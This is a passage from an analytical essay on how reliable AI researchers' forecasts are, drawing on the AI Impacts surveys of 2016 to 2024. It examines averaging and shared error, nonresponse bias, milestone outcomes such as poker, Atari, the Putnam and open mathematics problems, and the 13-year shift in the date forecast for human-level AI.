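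Averaging is easier to justify for the two question formats than for HLMI and FAOL. The two formats ask about the same event in nearly the same words, so their average is at least an estimate of when that event will happen. Respondents may think of HLMI and FAOL as different events, in which case the pooled curve doesn't estimate the date of either. thezvi would instead drop FAOL, treating the HLMI date of 2047 as what researchers think and the FAOL date of 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with other years. But the people who gave the later dates had just worked through several occupations, so it isn't obvious that they had thought less clearly. The former AI Impacts employee can't tell from the results whether the median researcher expects artificial general intelligence in the foreseeable future or perhaps never. On present evidence, it is better to print both dates side by side,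 along with the 17 and 34 years for the two formats.

In a footnote, Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He calls this "a rather philosophical point", but it affects how to read the spread of forecasts, even among people who answered the same question in the same format. The surveys can't show whether a change of format would affect all respondents alike. If it would double everyone's estimate of the time remaining, the respondents would stay in the same order and their disagreement would be real. If it would move some people's dates by forty years and others' not at all, part of the spread would come from answers that each person might easily have given differently.

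## Evidence from outcomes: are AI researchers reliable forecasters of AI?

A researcher can disagree with colleagues, answer differently when the wording changes, and still be roughly right. Only outcomes can show whether the forecasts were accurate. In 2016, respondents gave 20 of the 32 narrow milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Grace and colleagues wrote that these milestones would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

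### How far AI Impacts trusts its respondents

In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues mostly give reasons to doubt the forecasts. Their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly. Respondents also disagree so much that only some of them can be near the truth. Average answers change with the wording of the question, which suggests that even the average answer to a particular question isn't an accurate guide. However, averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings, and AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. Grace and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

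The paper on the first survey was more hopeful about expert forecasts. It mentioned psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study, in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but said that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular over long periods, that AI performance shows similar trends, and that experts could use them. It reported the disagreement and the wording effects without treating either as evidence that the experts were inaccurate.

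By the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues were treating both disagreement and inconsistency as evidence that the forecasts were inaccurate. They added that they knew of no unusual forecasting skill among the respondents, and that educated guesses are unreliable but are all anyone has. The journal version drops those two remarks but keeps the argument about inaccuracy. Neither later paper scores the 2016 forecasts against what happened, although seven years of outcomes were available by the 2023 survey.

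Grace is blunter in the methods FAQ, where AI Impacts lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as the first serious limitation of the survey. Grace still sees two uses for the predictions. They refute the belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and they give policymakers something to go on, since policymakers have to bet on some guess about the future anyway. The first use doesn't require accuracy, since a survey can show that researchers are worried even if they are wrong to be. The second requires only that the predictions be better than the unstated guesses policymakers would otherwise rely on. Grace recommends treating the predicted dates as rough estimates and a reason for more careful analysis.

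### Disagreement, averaging and shared error

In the FAQ, Grace infers from the disagreement that respondents must each be fairly inaccurate on average, but says that this leaves open how good the aggregate is. That is correct, and for single-number forecasts it follows from an identity:

(group average − truth)² = average of (individual − truth)² − variance of the individual forecasts

Suppose one researcher says 2030, another says 2060, and the truth is 2045. Each is off by 15 years, but their average is exactly right. If the truth is 2026, they are off by 4 and 34 years, and their average is off by 19. They disagree by the same amount in both cases, so disagreement sets a minimum for the average individual error but doesn't show how far off the average forecast is. It doesn't prove overconfidence either, because someone can be off by 34 years and still have given a range wide enough to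 include the truth.

Averaging removes the errors that respondents make independently, but not the errors they share. If σ is the typical size of an individual's error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If individual forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 20 years and are independent, the average of 1,714 forecasts has a standard error of about half a year. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the standard error is about 10 years, and adding another thousand respondents would barely reduce it.

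The wording experiments show that respondents share errors. More than 800 people answered the HLMI question in each format, so independent errors should have nearly cancelled out in each average, yet the two dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 17 years apart. At least one of those dates was therefore eight and a half years or more from the best available date. AI Impacts averages the two, which cancels the error only if the formats are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they are.

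### Who answered, and how much they had thought about it

Survey respondents can also share an error because of who chose to respond. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the whole group, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

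This probably doesn't shift the dates much. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with answers about HLMI, and the shortage of people from Asia, where respondents expected HLMI sooner, would make the aggregate date slightly too late. The shortage of industry researchers is a bigger concern for accuracy, because some of them know what unreleased systems can do.

There don't seem to have been many enthusiasts in the sample, though they could also have skewed it. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts also has a good reply to the charge that worried people produced the extinction result. Among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer to the extinction questions was still 5%.

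The survey data are less reassuring about how carefully respondents had considered their answers. In 2016, a third of respondents had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. For the question on social impacts, the FAQ's example of "a little" thought is that the subject "has come up in conversation a few times". The survey took 12 to 16 minutes, which may have been the longest some respondents had spent thinking about the subject. Others had thought about it much more, with 39% choosing "a lot" or "a great deal" in 2016. But a sample with few enthusiasts will also have few people who have worked hard on the question, so AI Impacts can't easily have few enthusiasts and also get well-considered answers.

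### The milestones of 2016

The table compares forecasts for eight milestones with what happened. The years for the 2016 survey come from the medians that Grace and colleagues published. For the 2023 survey, they gave exact figures only for the six tasks expected to take longest, and reported that the other 33 had at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. For tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 2022 dates were one year later on average.

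| Milestone | 50% by (2016 survey) | 50% by (2023 survey) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2033 or earlier | 2019: about on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | 2033 or earlier | Not by 2022: late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | 2033 or earlier | Not by 2022: late |
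| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2033 or earlier | 2020: early |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 2033 or earlier | 2022–23: early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2033 or earlier | 2025: very early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Unclear |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | not asked | 2050 | 2026: very early |

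Some of these verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the survey. The poker program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019, but not in a tournament like the World Series of Poker. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020, but the survey's wording is "all" Atari games. Both results were well known by June 2022, when *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, cited them. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active StarCraft II players in 2019, which falls short of the survey's milestone of beating the best players half the time from video alone. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write a good history essay. In 2025, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, where the top human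 score was 90.

It is hard to show that a task became feasible later than forecast, because respondents predict when a task will be feasible, not when someone will do it. In the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. Labs may have lost interest in StarCraft, for example. The same definition means that tasks done earlier than forecast became feasible even earlier, since a task that a lab completed in 2020 could have been feasible in 2019.

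Respondents in 2016 predicted dates that were too early for some games and physical tasks and much too late for writing and mathematics. Because the errors go in both directions, no simple correction, such as moving every date forward by a third, would fix them.

Grace and colleagues compared newer forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and only three earlier. Some of this apparent slowdown was automatic, because at least six of the 2016 dates had passed by October 2023, and any new forecast of a future date for those tasks had to be later.

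More worryingly, the 2023 respondents gave future dates for poker and Atari, years after Pluribus and Agent57 appeared. The organisers had kept all the old tasks, including any they thought machines had already done, and respondents could report a task as finished only by entering something like zero years. Some respondents may have read "all Atari games" strictly. Others probably didn't know about results outside their own specialty, which weakens the argument that researchers forecast well because they know the technology.

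### Mathematics

In 2023 the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of AI proving publishable theorems within 22 years, and a 50% chance of it solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. Grace and colleagues noted that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it achieved such mathematical results.

AI Impacts has since published results from its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that the more than 1,000 researchers surveyed gave a median date of about 2054 for the open problem. That is about four years later than the 2023 median. Todd adds that in September 2026, twenty-one months after the survey, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that by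 October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The survey requires the AI to solve one of a list of problems "without more input from humans", so a proof that mathematicians steered wouldn't count. With hundreds of solutions, at least one has very probably met this condition, and the definition of "feasible" requires only that a lab could have done it. The milestone on publishable theorems also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, so solving problems that people posed doesn't show that it has been met.

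How much this counts against a forecast depends on the probability the forecaster gave to an early date, which can't be worked out from the 50% year alone. For example, two hypothetical respondents, each described by a gamma curve, could both give 27 years for a 50% chance but differ in the probability they gave to an early date.

| | 80% range | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wide forecast (shape 1) | 4 to 90 years | 7.4% |
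| Narrower forecast (shape 3) | 11 to 54 years | 0.35% |

A solution in 2026 counts about 21 times as heavily against the narrower forecast as against the wider one. A well-calibrated person who gave 7% to each of 39 events should expect two or three of them to happen. Something with a probability of 0.35% should happen about once in 285 times. If the person really held the narrower forecast, they were badly overconfident about the near future, even though its range looks modest and covers more than four decades.

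However, the early arrivals of essays, the Putnam and open problems are closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones. All three came early largely because of progress in large language models, so someone who failed to foresee that progress would have been wrong about all of them.

The table also concerns averages, and individual respondents may have done much better or worse. Scoring one person's forecasts would reveal very little, because each person in 2023 forecast only four narrow tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated respondent has a 59% chance of missing at least one of four independent 80% ranges (1 − 0.8⁴). Pooling the ranges would work better. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymised 2023 data, so anyone could count how many individual ranges contained the outcome for the tasks that are now settled. If far fewer than 80% did, across tasks whose outcomes had different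 causes, that would be the most direct available evidence of individual overconfidence.

### Eighteen months of forecasts by other experts

Todd scored a range of recent forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

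These experts were mostly not AI Impacts' respondents. Apart from the 2054 date for mathematics, Todd's comparisons with experts appear to come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which Todd joined in August 2025. The scoring covers measures such as these:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September.
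- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average expert. AI reached 53% a year before that deadline.
- Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. It did so in April.

Todd also explains two of the mistakes that made some forecasts too slow. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. Benchmark progress tends to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Other people could easily have made the same mistakes, so they are plausible examples of shared errors, which averaging can't remove. They also qualify the hope in the first paper that experts would use regular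 trends, since experts have to choose the right trend and extend it correctly.

I would not conclude from this that researchers always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Progress was unusually fast during those 18 months, and several of the measures rose for the same reasons. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's report, also shows how little a forecast for a single date can reveal. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That seems to have happened 14 years early, but whether it surprised the experts depends on what probability they would have given for 2026. The report attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and half to disagreement between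 experts. If "variation" means variance, the spread of a typical expert's own forecast is about 70% as wide as the spread of all the forecasts combined.

### The thirteen-year shift

The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about 14 months apart. AI Impacts presents this as a change in researchers' views. Its summary of the 2023 results says that the expected time to human-level performance "dropped 1-5 decades", and Grace and colleagues don't list the change among their signs that the forecasts are inaccurate.

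Good forecasters respond to news, so a changed forecast can be reasonable, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The change also required less evidence than a 13-year shift suggests. In 2022 the aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and a year later the forecast for 2047 was 50%. Moving from 33% to 50% requires evidence only twice as likely if HLMI is coming by 2047 as if it isn't, which the year's events could reasonably have provided.

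The shift looks larger for individuals because their forecasts are narrower. If a forecaster's range is the right width, the squared changes in their mean forecast before the event should add up, on average, to the variance they started with. The gamma curve for the median answers in 2023 has a standard deviation of about 20 years and a variance of about 384. The estimated shift among people who answered with fixed probabilities was 12.5 years, which squares to 156. Treating the 50% date as the mean, about 40% of the total squared change such a person should expect before HLMI occurred within 14 months.

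This is mild evidence that individual ranges were too narrow. The 2022 forecasts were probably wider than the 2023 ones, which would reduce the percentage, and the year of ChatGPT may have been exceptionally informative. Forecasts for the narrow tasks moved much less, by one year on average, although most of those dates were already so close that they had little room to move. Researchers had come to expect machines to do everything much sooner. But among those who answered with fixed probabilities, the estimated change for publishable theorems was almost exactly zero, even though AI was about to do that kind of mathematics.
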